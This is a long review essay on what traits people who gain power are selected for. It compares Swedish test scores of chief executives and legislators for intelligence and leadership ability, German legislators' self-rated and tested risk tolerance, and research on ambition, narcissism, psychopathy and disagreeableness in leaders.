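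Some other careers select more strongly for intelligence. In 2011, mayors had the same average scores as chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, while doctors scored about 0.6 SD higher than mayors in cognitive ability and about the same in leadership. Academic economists also scored higher than mayors in cognitive ability but lower in leadership.

The military tests cover only men. To include women, Dal Bó and colleagues used a measure of how much people earn compared with others of similar age, education and employment. On this measure, mayors of both sexes together were about 1 SD above the population and members of parliament 1.4 SDs. The selection of women was, if anything, stronger. But earnings depend on much besides ability, including ambition. We also can't assume that the results hold in countries where candidates build a personal following and appeal directly to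 voters, let alone where rulers take power by force.

### Chief executives

Adams and colleagues sorted chief executives by company size, and 148 of them ran large companies, with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The median chief executive in this group ranked above 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability, 92 per cent in noncognitive ability and 74 per cent in height. That cognitive score corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than a fifth of the 148 were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability.

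Low scores were a serious obstacle. About a fifth of all men scored 3 or less on the cognitive test, but none of the 148 did, and the same was true of noncognitive ability. Even in companies with assets below 100 million kronor, only 0.4 per cent of chief executives had the lowest cognitive score, compared with 3.1 per cent of all men. This supports Klein's point that power can depend on intelligence without going to the most intelligent people.

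The next table compares the heads of large companies with other groups, in population SDs, using the averages Adams and colleagues report.

| Comparison group | Lead in cognitive ability | Lead in noncognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| All men | +1.04 | +1.30 |
| Heads of small companies | +0.59 | +0.70 |
| Finance professionals | +0.44 | +0.66 |
| Lawyers | +0.26 | +0.71 |
| Engineers | +0.03 | +0.84 |
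| Doctors | −0.17 | +0.57 |

Heads of large companies score far higher than men in general in both cognitive and noncognitive ability. They score only slightly higher than male engineers and doctors in cognitive ability, but more than half a standard deviation higher in noncognitive ability.

Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait adds to a man's chance of being a chief executive with the other two held equal. In a typical year, about 1.1 per cent of the men held such a post. One more SD of noncognitive ability raised the chance by 0.59 percentage points, one more SD of cognitive ability by 0.31 and one more SD of height by 0.12. Noncognitive ability therefore has 58 per cent of the total weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent (the figures are rounded). By these weights, one more centimetre of height raised the chance as much as 0.9 more IQ points.

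When Adams and colleagues used cognitive ability alone, its effect was 0.55 percentage points. Including noncognitive ability and height, which overlap with cognitive ability, reduced that effect by almost half. The weight for noncognitive ability may still be too low, because an interviewer's rating is probably less reliable than a written test.

These weights mainly describe how men come to run small companies, since most of the 26,000 did. Among chief executives, cognitive and noncognitive ability predicted company size about equally well. Intelligence therefore seems to matter more for becoming chief executive of a large company than for becoming a chief executive at all.

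### What noncognitive ability measures

Psychologists gave higher ratings to conscripts who took responsibility, persisted with plans, showed initiative, and were independent and outgoing. The rating also depends on emotional stability, which covers anxiety, control of nerves and tolerance of stress. A man who often gambled with other people's safety would be unlikely to impress an interviewer looking for responsibility, so the 58 per cent weight should not be read as a preference for reckless men.

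The rating overlaps with ambition, since persistence and initiative help people pursue rank, but it doesn't measure desire for power. A conscript's strong desire to serve in the military did not raise his rating and could even lower it. Calm people may be more comfortable with risk, so selecting for emotional stability may also select for some risk tolerance. Neither Swedish team measured risk tolerance or ambition directly, so their results can't show whether power selects for those traits more or less strongly than for intelligence.

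### Qualified men who did not rise

When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits using these weights, the median head of a large company scored higher than 95 per cent of men. More than 60,000 men had a better combination. The researchers knew the occupations of about 54,000 of them, and a third of these, roughly 18,000, worked in corporate management, which is more than 100 for every head of a large company. About 3,600 of these managers ran smaller companies.

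Some surplus was inevitable because there were so few top posts. But if the three traits alone had decided who got them, the 148 posts would have gone to the 148 men with the best combinations, and the median head of a large company would have ranked above 99.99 per cent of men.

We can roughly estimate how much cognitive and noncognitive ability matter. Suppose everything that helps a career, including luck, adds up to a total that follows a bell curve, and the 148 are the men in the sample with the highest totals. Their average total would be about 3.9 SDs above the mean. Their average cognitive ability is 1.04 SDs above the mean, so cognitive ability would correlate with the total at about 0.27. The same reasoning gives a correlation of 0.33 for noncognitive ability. If the two abilities correlate with each other at 0.34, as Dal Bó and colleagues found for their cognitive and leadership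 scores, they would together explain about 14 per cent of the variation in the total. Most of the variation would come from other things, including whether a man wanted such a job.

Adams and colleagues accept that pressure, uncertainty and publicity put some able men off the top job, but they doubt that this fully explains why so few held it. The 18,000 had already chosen careers in management, so a dislike of business can't be the reason. By definition, only 74 of the 148 heads of large companies had a better combination than the median head. If preferences alone explained the numbers, more than 99 per cent of the able managers would have been unwilling to take the top job.

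This is a strong argument that preferences aren't the only cause, but it doesn't show that ambition matters little. A man can enjoy running a department without being willing to spend twenty years competing to run the company. Knüpfer, one of the researchers, gave preferences more weight when interviewed for Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*. He suggested that many of the most able people may not think the pay is worth the pressure.

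Adams and colleagues also suggest that experience, connections and luck matter. A valuable internship or an early acquaintance with the right person could help someone advance faster than a more talented rival. These small advantages can accumulate, since each promotion gives a manager experience that helps to win the next one.

Risk-taking could also contribute, as it does in the contest models. The Swedish scores fit the models' prediction that winners will be somewhat more able than average, but they don't show whether the winners were also much bolder.

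Founders' test scores are weak evidence that boldness made up for lower ability. Starting a company is usually riskier than joining one, and founders who ran their own family firms scored 0.23 SD lower in cognitive ability and 0.12 SD lower in noncognitive ability than chief executives of non-family companies of similar size. But these gaps shrank by about half or more when the researchers compared men in the same industry. Men who inherited family firms also scored lower than other chief executives, although they had not taken a founder's risk.

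### Studies outside Sweden

Psychologists have also studied intelligence and leadership in many other settings, including groups much less powerful than parliaments and boards. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the two. The figure rose to 0.27 when they corrected for range restriction, which lowers a correlation when the people sampled differ little in intelligence. If everyone in a management programme has passed an entrance test, for example, intelligence will appear to matter less than it does in the population. Even at 0.27, intelligence accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in leadership.

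Correlations were higher when researchers used people's impressions of someone's intelligence instead of written tests. Groups may therefore reward appearing clever more than actual intelligence. People may also assume that whoever leads them must be intelligent, which would raise these correlations too.

We can't tell from the meta-analysis whether intelligence matters more than personality. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) note that an earlier meta-analysis found correlations of 0.16 to 0.24 between personality traits and effective leadership, close to the 0.21 for intelligence. Neither meta-analysis tested intelligence and personality together, so some of the correlation for each may be due to the other. Adams and colleagues' model avoids this problem for the traits it includes, which is a good reason to give it more weight when comparing their effects.

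### Whether a leader can be too intelligent

The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. In his theory, people can follow a leader's reasoning only if they are at most about one standard deviation less intelligent than the leader, and anyone more intelligent than the leader may challenge it. A leader's influence depends on the share of the group who can follow the reasoning minus the share who could challenge it.

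Suppose a leader's IQ is 0.5 SD above the group's average. About 38 per cent of the group can follow the leader and 31 per cent could challenge them, a difference of 7 percentage points. At 1.2 SDs above average, the shares are 31 and 12 per cent, and the difference peaks at 19 percentage points. At 2 SDs, hardly anyone could challenge the leader, but only 14 per cent can follow, and the difference falls to 11 percentage points. The best IQ for a leader is therefore about 18 points above the group's average, so a more intelligent group should prefer a more intelligent leader.

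Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated how far each manager behaved like an effective leader. The researchers estimated that subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings to peak at a manager IQ of about 124. After they allowed for personality, age and sex, ratings peaked at about 120, which was not significantly different from the prediction. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that the decline in ratings was clear above 128. Very intelligent managers used good leadership methods less but did not use harmful ones more.

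The managers in this study already held their posts, and the ratings measured what the people around them thought of them, not their results. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where others judge leaders mainly on whether they meet targets.

The Swedish data are consistent with his view of chief executives. Men with the highest cognitive score, 9, were about four times as common among the heads of large companies (17 per cent) as in the population (4 per cent), while men with a score of 8 were less than three times as common. Chief executives' pay also continued to rise with cognitive ability, with no sign of a penalty even in the top 1 per cent of men. Any loss of standing among colleagues evidently did not keep very intelligent men out of these posts.

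Elections may be less favourable to bright candidates. Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's research on American presidents, in which the brightest tended to perform better in office but had won by the narrowest margins. That research covers only winners, so it can't show how many bright candidates lost.

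## Studies of risk-taking among people in power

Members of the German parliament rate their own willingness to take risks much higher than other Germans rate theirs. Chief executives and entrepreneurs tend to rate themselves similarly. The difference is smaller when people choose between bets instead of rating themselves. Few researchers have tested how powerful people gamble when others would bear the loss.

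### Surveys of German legislators

About 20,000 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, regularly rate their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). In December 2011, Heß, von Scheve and colleagues asked all 620 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for the same rating, and reported the results in *Sind Politiker risikofreudiger als das Volk?* ("Are politicians fonder of risk than the people?", 2013). The 175 members who replied averaged 6.4, compared with 4.5 for the population in 2011 and 4.8 in 2012.

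*Reluctant to Reform?* (Thomas, Heß and Wagner, 2017) added senior officials and people with higher education to the comparison. In 2014, 106 senior officials from federal and state ministries averaged 5.7. In 2012, men with higher education averaged 5.4 and women with higher education 4.7. The officials were only slightly bolder than the educated men, while the legislators were a full point bolder than those men.

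The legislators' answers also varied less than the public's, with a standard deviation of 1.68 compared with 2.23. Few legislators called themselves timid, but as a group they were not extreme risk-takers. If the public's answers follow a bell curve, about a quarter of Germans in 2012 were more willing to take risks than the average member of the Bundestag.

The comparison depends heavily on the year chosen. Heß and colleagues took most of their population figures from 2009, the last year the panel had asked about separate kinds of risk. The public averaged only 3.7 that year, in the middle of the financial crisis. By 2012 the average had risen by about one point, which is as large as the gap between legislators and male graduates.

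This affects the comparison with self-employed people, who also have uncertain careers. With age, sex, education and trust in others held equal, legislators rated themselves 1.8 points higher than the self-employed. But the self-employed had answered in 2009, and if their answers recovered as much as the public's did, the gap in 2012 would have been about 0.7 points.

The same researchers later surveyed 123 of the 512 members of four state parliaments, in Berlin, Brandenburg, Lower Saxony and Baden-Württemberg. State legislators reported slightly less willingness than Bundestag members to take most kinds of risk, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The researchers then paired each of the 298 legislators with a household survey respondent of the same sex, the same education and almost the same age. Legislators remained bolder for every kind of risk. They also remained bolder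 when the researchers drew the pairs only from people with a strong interest in politics and a clear party preference.

That last comparison suggests that interest in politics alone doesn't explain the gap. Some of the filtering may still happen long before an election. Heß and colleagues cite 2012 research by Cindy Kam in which people who liked risk were more likely to attend political meetings, hand out leaflets and campaign. Parties recruit many of their candidates from people who do these things.

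### How far to trust the answers

Only 28 per cent of the Bundestag's members replied, and their average would be too high to represent the whole Bundestag if bolder members were more likely to reply. Heß and colleagues calculated that if the whole Bundestag were only as willing to take risks as the public was in 2012, the 445 members who did not reply would have to average 4.1, well below the public. They consider this implausible.

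Their calculation is a good argument that the gap is not zero, but it could still be much smaller than it looks. If the members who did not reply were exactly like the public, the whole Bundestag would average 5.2, and its lead over the public would shrink from 1.6 points to less than half a point. A bias that strong seems unlikely. The researchers had announced a survey about decision strategies, without mentioning risk, and promised five euros to a children's cancer charity for each reply, which should not have especially attracted risk-takers. Members who replied also closely resembled the whole Bundestag in age and sex. However, the researchers could not rule out that staff filled in some of the forms.

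Legislators may also have exaggerated their boldness. Heß and colleagues doubt this because they see no social norm about how much risk a person should be willing to take. But when Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues asked German legislators about risk a decade later, they treated the answers with caution because politicians may want to seem "not timid" (*Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, 2023).

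One question in the Bundestag survey asked members to make a hypothetical investment decision instead of describing themselves. They imagined winning €100,000 in a lottery and being offered an investment by a reputable bank. They could invest all, some or none of the money, and whatever they invested was equally likely to double or halve within two years, an average gain of 25 per cent. Sixty-two per cent of members would have invested nothing, compared with 76 per cent of the public and 65 per cent of the self-employed. The average investment was about €16,000 among members, €9,000 among the public and €14,000 among the self-employed.

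If willingness to invest follows a bell curve, these answers put members about 0.4 SD above the public. When the same groups rated their willingness to take risks with investments, the gap was almost 0.8 SD, so it was roughly half as large when people faced a specific offer. Some of the remaining gap may reflect income rather than temperament, since Bundestag members are well paid and could more easily afford to lose part of the money.

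But the lottery question may not be the better measure. It covers one kind of bet, and answers to a single choice are noisy, which makes real gaps look smaller. Other researchers have found that answers to the panel's general question predict how people choose in lotteries with real money. Frey and colleagues found in 2017 that self-ratings predicted behaviour better than experiments did, because each experiment tests only a narrow task.

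### Different kinds of risk

The Bundestag survey also covered six areas of life. The last column of the table shows members' lead over the public, divided by the public's SD. All the leads are probably too large because the public answered in 2009, but their order is still informative.

| Kind of risk | Bundestag, 2011 | Public, 2009 | Self-employed, 2009 | Members' lead over the public (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
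| Career | 6.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.22 |
| In general | 6.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 1.21 |
| Trusting strangers | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 1.05 |
| Health | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| Investments | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| Sport and leisure | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.68 |
| Driving | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.54 |

Members' lead is more than twice as large for careers as for driving, as we should expect if people choose occupations that suit them. Only a small share of aspiring politicians ever make a living from politics, and those who do can lose their jobs at the next election. Anyone who hates that prospect will probably choose another profession. Dangerous driving doesn't help a political career, so the lead there must come from whatever boldness in different areas has in common.

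A person's willingness to risk their own career is, by itself, weak evidence of their willingness to risk other people's lives. A lawyer who leaves her firm to stand for parliament knows what she could lose, accepts it, and can probably go back to the law. If she later votes on whether to send soldiers into battle, the soldiers bear most of the risk, and her concern for them may affect her vote far more than her taste for risk does. She could consistently be bold in the first decision and very careful in the second.

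Bundestag members rated their risk-taking as investors at 3.6 out of 10, which is fairly cautious. But someone who is careful with his own savings can still be careless with public money, because he does not bear the loss. A high score for career risk is therefore evidence that a politician tolerates risk, but it does not show that he is reckless.

Some evidence suggests that politicians' attitudes to risk in other areas carry over into their political decisions. Bundestag members rated their willingness to take risks in political decisions at 6.0, and those who reported more willingness in other areas tended to report more in politics too. Some of that pattern would appear if certain members habitually chose high numbers on questionnaires, however they acted in office. Votes are stronger evidence, and a 2016 University of Michigan dissertation found that risk-averse politicians were more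 likely to vote to keep existing policy, although ideology accounted for at least part of the connection.

### Decisions on behalf of other people

Ambuehl and colleagues observed legislators making decisions with small but real consequences for others. They invited all 2,588 members of the federal and state parliaments in 2021, and 423 (16.3 per cent) took part. Five citizens ranked three political foundations, and each legislator chose on their behalf which foundation should receive €30. Legislators saw letters instead of the foundations' names, so they could not simply reward their own side.

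In one case, three citizens ranked foundation A first and foundation B second, while the other two ranked B first and A last. A majority vote would have picked A, but about three-quarters of legislators chose B, which nobody ranked last. In a more lopsided case, four citizens ranked A first, one ranked it last, and all five ranked B second. A quarter of legislators still chose B.

They did this although they believed it would leave the group worse off. Legislators estimated that a citizen would pay about €18 to get a first choice, €6 to get a second choice, and a little under €1 to prevent a last choice. On those estimates, A was worth about €71 to the group in the lopsided case and B €32. Across all six cases, legislators would have chosen the majority's favourite 64 per cent of the time if they had always maximised the total value, but they chose it 41 per cent of the time.

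The University of Mannheim's *How Politicians Really Decide* (2026), a summary of the experiment, calls this "safety-first" logic. The phrase fits only loosely, because everyone's outcome was certain whichever foundation a legislator picked. The experiment therefore measured concern for the people who would do worst. The choice becomes one about risk if we imagine a citizen who does not know which of the five she will be. In the lopsided case, A would give her an 80 per cent chance of her first choice and a 20 per cent chance of her last, while B would guarantee her second. A legislator who picks B is making the cautious choice for her, but he might also pick it out of fairness, without thinking about risk.

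The public made nearly the same choices. Among people who also estimated what citizens would pay, Ambuehl and colleagues report that legislators chose the compromise 56 per cent of the time and members of the public 53 per cent. Time spent in parliament made no clear difference either. So legislators were no less protective of losers than the people they represented, at least with €30 at stake, complete anonymity and no party to please. Ambuehl and colleagues designed the experiment to remove political pressure and do not claim that it predicts how legislators behave under it.

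In a second task, legislators decided which payment plans a citizen could choose from, such as €24 in six months, or €6 immediately plus €3 in six months. More than half removed the least patient plan, which paid the least in total. On average, they expected that 22 per cent of citizens would have chosen one of the options they removed. The decision concerned patience rather than risk, and the public removed such options slightly more often than legislators did. But the result suggests that many people, elected or not, would impose what they consider a sensible choice on someone who did not ask for help.

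Evidence from outside Germany is mixed. In a 2018 study, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave hypothetical decisions to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. When policies had uncertain results, the politicians were more inclined than citizens to choose the riskier one, but their attitude to risk depended heavily on whether the wording emphasised gains or losses. They were also more inclined than citizens to keep a policy already in place and to continue a failing project because of what it had already cost. Continuing a failing project can feel safe but is risky, and doing so because of past spending is closer to recklessness than to a taste for adventure.

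Heß and colleagues point out that Sheffer's samples were not representative. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer, which found that politicians and the public often differ less in how they make decisions than people believe.

### Chief executives and entrepreneurs

In a study published in 2013, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to senior executives. Chief executives were more risk-tolerant and more optimistic than the general public, and their attitudes were related to how their companies raised and spent money. This resembles the German result and has the same weakness, because the executives already held their posts when they took the tests.

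Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' overconfidence by how they handled their stock options rather than by asking them about themselves. These options let executives buy their company's shares at a fixed price. An executive's job and reputation already depend on the company, so a prudent executive should cash in valuable options fairly early and invest the money elsewhere. They classed executives who repeatedly held on too long as overconfident. These executives were more likely to buy other companies, and share prices reacted worse when they announced a purchase.

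An executive might also keep options because he likes risk or has good news that investors lack. Investors' poor opinion of the purchases is evidence against his having such news. Their opinion also fits overconfidence better than risk tolerance, since a risk-tolerant executive with accurate beliefs would have no reason to overpay. However, the findings are about what overconfident executives do once in charge, and do not show that overconfidence helped them get there.

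In a 2016 study, Matthew Cain and Stephen McKeon tested whether chief executives who take risks in their private lives also take them at work. They treated holding a private pilot's licence as a sign of a taste for personal risk. The pilots' companies had more volatile share prices, which they traced to decisions about debt and acquisitions. A licence is better evidence than a questionnaire answer because getting one takes time and money. But the boards of adventurous companies may prefer adventurous people, in which case some of the risk would have been there whoever they chose.

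The findings on entrepreneurs give reason to be cautious about self-ratings. In a large experiment published in 2016, Martin Koudstaal, Randolph Sloof and Mirjam van Praag compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees. Entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than either group, but they were not distinctly more tolerant of risk when they chose between gambles for real money. Possible losses did deter them less than the other groups. Someone like this may reject a gamble whose prizes vary widely but accept one that could leave him worse off than he started. A general question about willingness to take risks does not separate these two attitudes, and legislators' answers to the German survey may also combine them.

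### Whether institutions contain risk-taking politicians

Economists often complain that politicians avoid large structural reforms, and Thomas and colleagues asked whether timidity explains this. The surveys suggest it does not, since both legislators and the officials who prepare their laws call themselves bolder than the public. The Bundestag also passed 1,569 legal acts between 2002 and 2013, although most made small changes. Thomas and colleagues therefore looked for the obstacle in interest groups and in the many parties and institutions that can veto a proposal.

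They suggest that this may be a strength of democracy. Politics selects people who are willing to act, while courts, coalition partners, interest groups and somewhat more cautious officials restrain them. Populist campaigns can bring forward candidates who are very willing to take risks, and a good constitution would stop such "political rookies and gamblers" from doing dangerous things. Heß and colleagues have since developed this view into a division of labour, in which a country benefits from a few people prepared to take risks when no safe choice exists, as in a war, provided that others can check them.

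The argument is plausible, but the surveys do not test it, because they measure how people describe themselves, not what institutions prevented them from doing. Testing it would require comparing similar politicians under strong and weak checks. Large reforms may also be rare for the simpler reason that people who gamble with their careers are cautious about policy. They may even avoid controversial reforms because they want to win the next election.

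Officials are also a weaker restraint than the argument implies, because they too are about 0.4 SD more risk-tolerant than the public. Deciding in a group does not guarantee caution either. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive and that some experiments have found groups taking more risk than their members would alone. Vetoes mainly stop actions that need someone else's approval, so they offer less protection against a leader who can act first and seek approval later, or against the risk of doing nothing.

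### Risk tolerance compared with intelligence

The German surveys allow a rough comparison with the Swedish test scores. The next table divides each gap by 2.23 points, the public's standard deviation on the risk question in 2009. This assumes that the standard deviation was similar in later years.

| Members of parliament | Comparison group | Trait | Lead (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Public, 2009 | Risk tolerance | 1.21 |
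| German | Public, 2011 | Risk tolerance | 0.85 |
| German | Public, 2012 | Risk tolerance | 0.72 |
| German | Men with higher education, 2012 | Risk tolerance | 0.45 |
| German | Ministry officials, 2014 | Risk tolerance | 0.31 |
| Swedish | All men tested | Cognitive ability | 0.84 |

Excluding the crisis year of 2009, German legislators exceed the public in risk tolerance by about as much as Swedish legislators exceed other men in cognitive ability. The differences between 0.72, 0.84 and 0.85 are not meaningful, because chance variation in who replied to the Bundestag survey could shift the German figures by about 0.1 in either direction.

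The lead falls to 0.45 SD when we compare legislators with educated men. This comparison is slightly too strict, because about a third of German legislators are women, and educated women gave lower answers than educated men. Legislators lead graduates with the same mix of men and women by about 0.55 SD. Thomas and colleagues consider the graduate comparison irrelevant to their question of whether politicians represent the whole public, but it is highly relevant to selection because most legislators are graduates.

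Swedish members of parliament scored 0.84 SD above the average man in cognitive ability. The scores that Adams and colleagues report imply that lawyers were about 0.8 SD above average, engineers 1.0 and doctors 1.2, so legislators were level with lawyers and below engineers and doctors. These are demanding professions, and legislators may still have been somewhat abler than the average graduate. But their lead in intelligence largely disappears when they are compared with highly educated professionals, while German legislators keep more than half of their lead in risk tolerance when compared with graduates. If both patterns hold within one country, politics selects more strongly for risk tolerance than for intelligence among the people most likely to enter it.

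That condition is very uncertain, because nobody has measured both traits in the same group of politicians. The two countries choose candidates differently, and the measures differ greatly in quality, since Swedish conscripts had to solve problems while German legislators only ticked a number. On the lottery question, which required a choice, the legislators differed from the public by about 0.4 SD, half the Swedish figure.

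The risk question is probably less reliable than the Swedish test, and this difference biases the comparison the other way. If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.9, as in the earlier illustration, the true gaps would be about 1.0 SD for risk tolerance and 0.9 SD for cognitive ability, and the lead over male graduates in risk tolerance would rise from 0.45 to 0.63 SD.

The Swedes took their test at 18, while the Germans answered in office, so holding power may have raised or lowered the German figures. About 90 per cent of the Swedish men took the test, but only 28 per cent of the Bundestag replied. If the other members were no bolder than the public, the Bundestag's average lead over the public in 2012 would be only 0.2 SD. The German gap in risk-taking could therefore plausibly be anywhere from well below the Swedish gap in intelligence to slightly above it.

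## Studies of ambition, narcissism and psychopathy in leaders

Almost everyone who holds high office wanted it, so finding ambition among the powerful proves little. Researchers learn more by measuring traits before careers begin and by separating the decision to seek power from success in getting it. Studies that do this suggest that ambition matters a great deal, mainly because it determines who competes. The evidence on narcissism and psychopathy is weaker than their reputation suggests. Leaders are somewhat more narcissistic than other people and slightly more psychopathic, and one careful pair of studies found that selfish and aggressive students gained no more power than kind ones. But small differences in these traits can still matter in the highest posts.

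### Wanting power and winning it

An invented example shows the need to separate ambition's effect on standing for office from its effect on winning. Of 1,000 law students, 200 say they very much want to hold elected office. Twenty years later, 60 of those 200 have stood for parliament and 12 have won. Of the other 800, 40 have stood and 8 have won. The ambitious students were six times as likely to become legislators (6 per cent against 1 per cent). But one in five candidates won in each group, so ambition made people more likely to stand but did not help candidates win.

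If ambition follows a bell curve, the new legislators are on average about 0.7 SD more ambitious than their old classmates, but no more ambitious than the candidates they beat. A survey of sitting legislators could not show this, and it would also count any taste for power they acquired in office.

For *It Takes a Candidate* (2005), Jennifer Lawless and Richard Fox surveyed almost 3,800 lawyers, business leaders, educators and political activists in the United States in 2001. These people were well placed to run for office, whether or not they ever did. Among the men, 59 per cent had considered running, compared with 43 per cent of the women, a gap of about 0.4 SD. Women who run win about as often as men, so Lawless and Fox examined the decision to run to explain why women are under-represented. They found that women were less likely than men with similar credentials to think themselves qualified.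 The decision to run therefore depends partly on self-confidence, which could favour people who overrate themselves even if voters do not favour them.

About half of the whole sample had considered running. If politicians come only from the half with the stronger desire for office, they should average at least 0.8 SD above their professional peers in that desire. This rough minimum exceeds the German legislators' lead over other graduates in risk tolerance, and Swedish legislators had almost no lead over lawyers in cognitive ability. However, desire for office is narrower than ambition. A surgeon who would never stand for parliament may want just as badly to run her hospital, so part of the 0.8 SD reflects a preference for politics rather than greater ambition.

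*On the Value of Aiming High* (2012), by Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller, examined ambition across careers rather than in one kind of post. It used the records of 717 people from a study, begun by the psychologist Lewis Terman in the 1920s, that followed very intelligent Californian children for seven decades. The more ambitious participants got more education, more prestigious jobs and higher incomes. People who were more intelligent, conscientious and extraverted tended to be more ambitious, as did those whose parents had prestigious occupations. A contest that rewards ambition will therefore also select somewhat for intelligence. But because everyone in the sample was highly intelligent, the study is poorly suited to comparing the importance of intelligence and ambition in the wider population. It also measured career success rather than power.

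### Narcissism

Psychologists study dark traits in leaders partly because people who badly want rank may also be more willing to mistreat others to get it. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) pooled 18 samples, with 3,131 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and becoming a leader. The correlation rose to 0.16 when they corrected for unreliable measures.

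We can convert this correlation into SDs with the same arithmetic we used for rulers' intelligence. If one person in ten leads, leaders average 1.75 SDs above the mean on the total of everything that helps someone become a leader. Multiplying 1.75 by the correlation gives the number of SDs by which leaders exceed the mean on the trait. The next table shows the results for narcissism and for two traits from earlier meta-analyses.

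| Trait | Correlation with leadership | Lead of the top tenth (SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Intelligence | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Narcissism | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Narcissism, when raters had known the person for a week or more | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The researchers corrected these figures in different ways, so small differences between them mean little. Still, narcissism seems to matter less than intelligence, and the advantage it gives may fade. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known someone for less than a week, twice as high as when they had known the person longer, though chance could explain the difference. Most of the samples were students, who typically rated one another after a group discussion with no appointed leader. Such studies are better evidence about first impressions than about long political careers.

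Narcissists' advantage is explained by their tendency to be extraverted. Narcissism correlates with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion correlates with becoming a leader at 0.33. Extraversion alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.18 between narcissism and becoming a leader, slightly more than the 0.16 that Grijalva and colleagues found. When they controlled for extraversion, the weight of narcissism fell to −0.03, which is practically zero. In Sober's terms, there is selection of narcissists but no selection for narcissism. A group that chooses its most outgoing member will still tend to get a more narcissistic leader.

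Narcissistic leaders are, on average, about as effective as other leaders. Across 32 samples of working adults, the correlation between narcissism and effectiveness as a leader was 0.03. It was 0.04 when supervisors rated the leaders and 0.02 when colleagues did, but 0.29 when leaders rated themselves. In six groups of American employees, however, Grijalva and colleagues found that moderately narcissistic leaders did best. They suggest that slightly narcissistic leaders are confident in their ability to influence people, while very narcissistic ones show off and exploit others.

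### Psychopathy

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) did a similar analysis of psychopathy in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, using 92 samples. Medical News Today reports that people with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders and slightly less likely to be effective ones, but both correlations were weak. If the correlation with becoming a leader were 0.1, for example, people in the top tenth for leadership would average 0.18 SD more psychopathy than the population. Harms told the outlet that psychopathic leaders made no difference to a company's profits, although their subordinates would hate them.

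Landay's team, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), concluded that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They were more concerned that organisations do nothing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies, while women who behave in stereotypically male ways are penalised. This is a fair reading of a weak correlation. Companies presumably do not want callous and dishonest managers, so a good selection process would make psychopathy clearly rarer among leaders than among everyone else. Landay told Medical Xpress (2018) that companies should ask a candidate's peers and subordinates how the candidate behaves and rely less on quarterly results.

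A weak average may also combine opposite effects. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and the long-term future posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides psychopathy into callousness, superficial charm and manipulation, which could help someone rise, and impulsive and antisocial behaviour, which is associated with prison, psychiatric admission and homelessness. If this is right, routes to power filter out recklessness that comes from poor self-control but still admit people who calmly impose risks on others. The essay cites a 2010 study by Paul Babiak and colleagues in which psychopathic managers got bad reviews from subordinates but sometimes good ones from supervisors, who usually decide promotions.

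### Disagreeable students fourteen years later

Most of this research measured personality and leadership at about the same time, so it can't rule out that leading made people more callous. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, measured personality first. Their first study followed 457 people who had taken a personality test as undergraduates or business students at three American universities. An average of 14 years later, they reported their rank, control over subordinates and power at work. A second study did the same with 214 people.

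Anderson and colleagues asked about power instead of pay because the two don't always go together. A lawyer, for example, can have a prestigious, well-paid job but little influence in her own firm. The researchers called people disagreeable if they tended to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. These traits overlap heavily with psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

Each additional standard deviation (SD) of extraversion predicted 0.25 SD more power in the first study and 0.24 SD more in the second. The figures for disagreeableness were 0.05 and 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. Moderately disagreeable people gained no more power than very agreeable or very disagreeable people. The result was the same for men and women, for large and small organisations, and for people who changed jobs often or rarely. College grades also did not predict power among the 317 people whose grades were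 available, though students admitted to the same few universities differ less in ability than the public does.

To explain the result, Anderson and colleagues examined four kinds of behaviour that might bring power: intimidating people, playing office politics, being generous and being competent. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which predicted more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which predicted less power. The two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, a manager who shouts at his staff may get his way in meetings but find that nobody supports him for promotion.

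If this explanation is correct, disagreeable people should do better where intimidation works better or goodwill matters less. Anderson and colleagues looked for such an effect in firms with combative cultures. The estimates in both studies were slightly in that direction, but small enough to be due to chance. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, but he expects some similarity because politicians also need alliances, which toxic behaviour makes harder to keep. A ruler who holds power by force may depend less on goodwill.

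These studies are the best evidence here on whether unpleasant people rise, since personality at 20 cannot be a consequence of power at 35. But only about a third of the people invited to the first study took part, though their personalities resembled those of non-participants. Participants in that study also rated their own power. The most important limit is that the participants were mid-career graduates, and hardly any of them can have become as powerful as a head of government or the founder of a giant company.

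The results fit the two meta-analyses well. Outgoing and assertive people gain power, narcissists gain some because many are outgoing, and callousness in itself brings little or no power.

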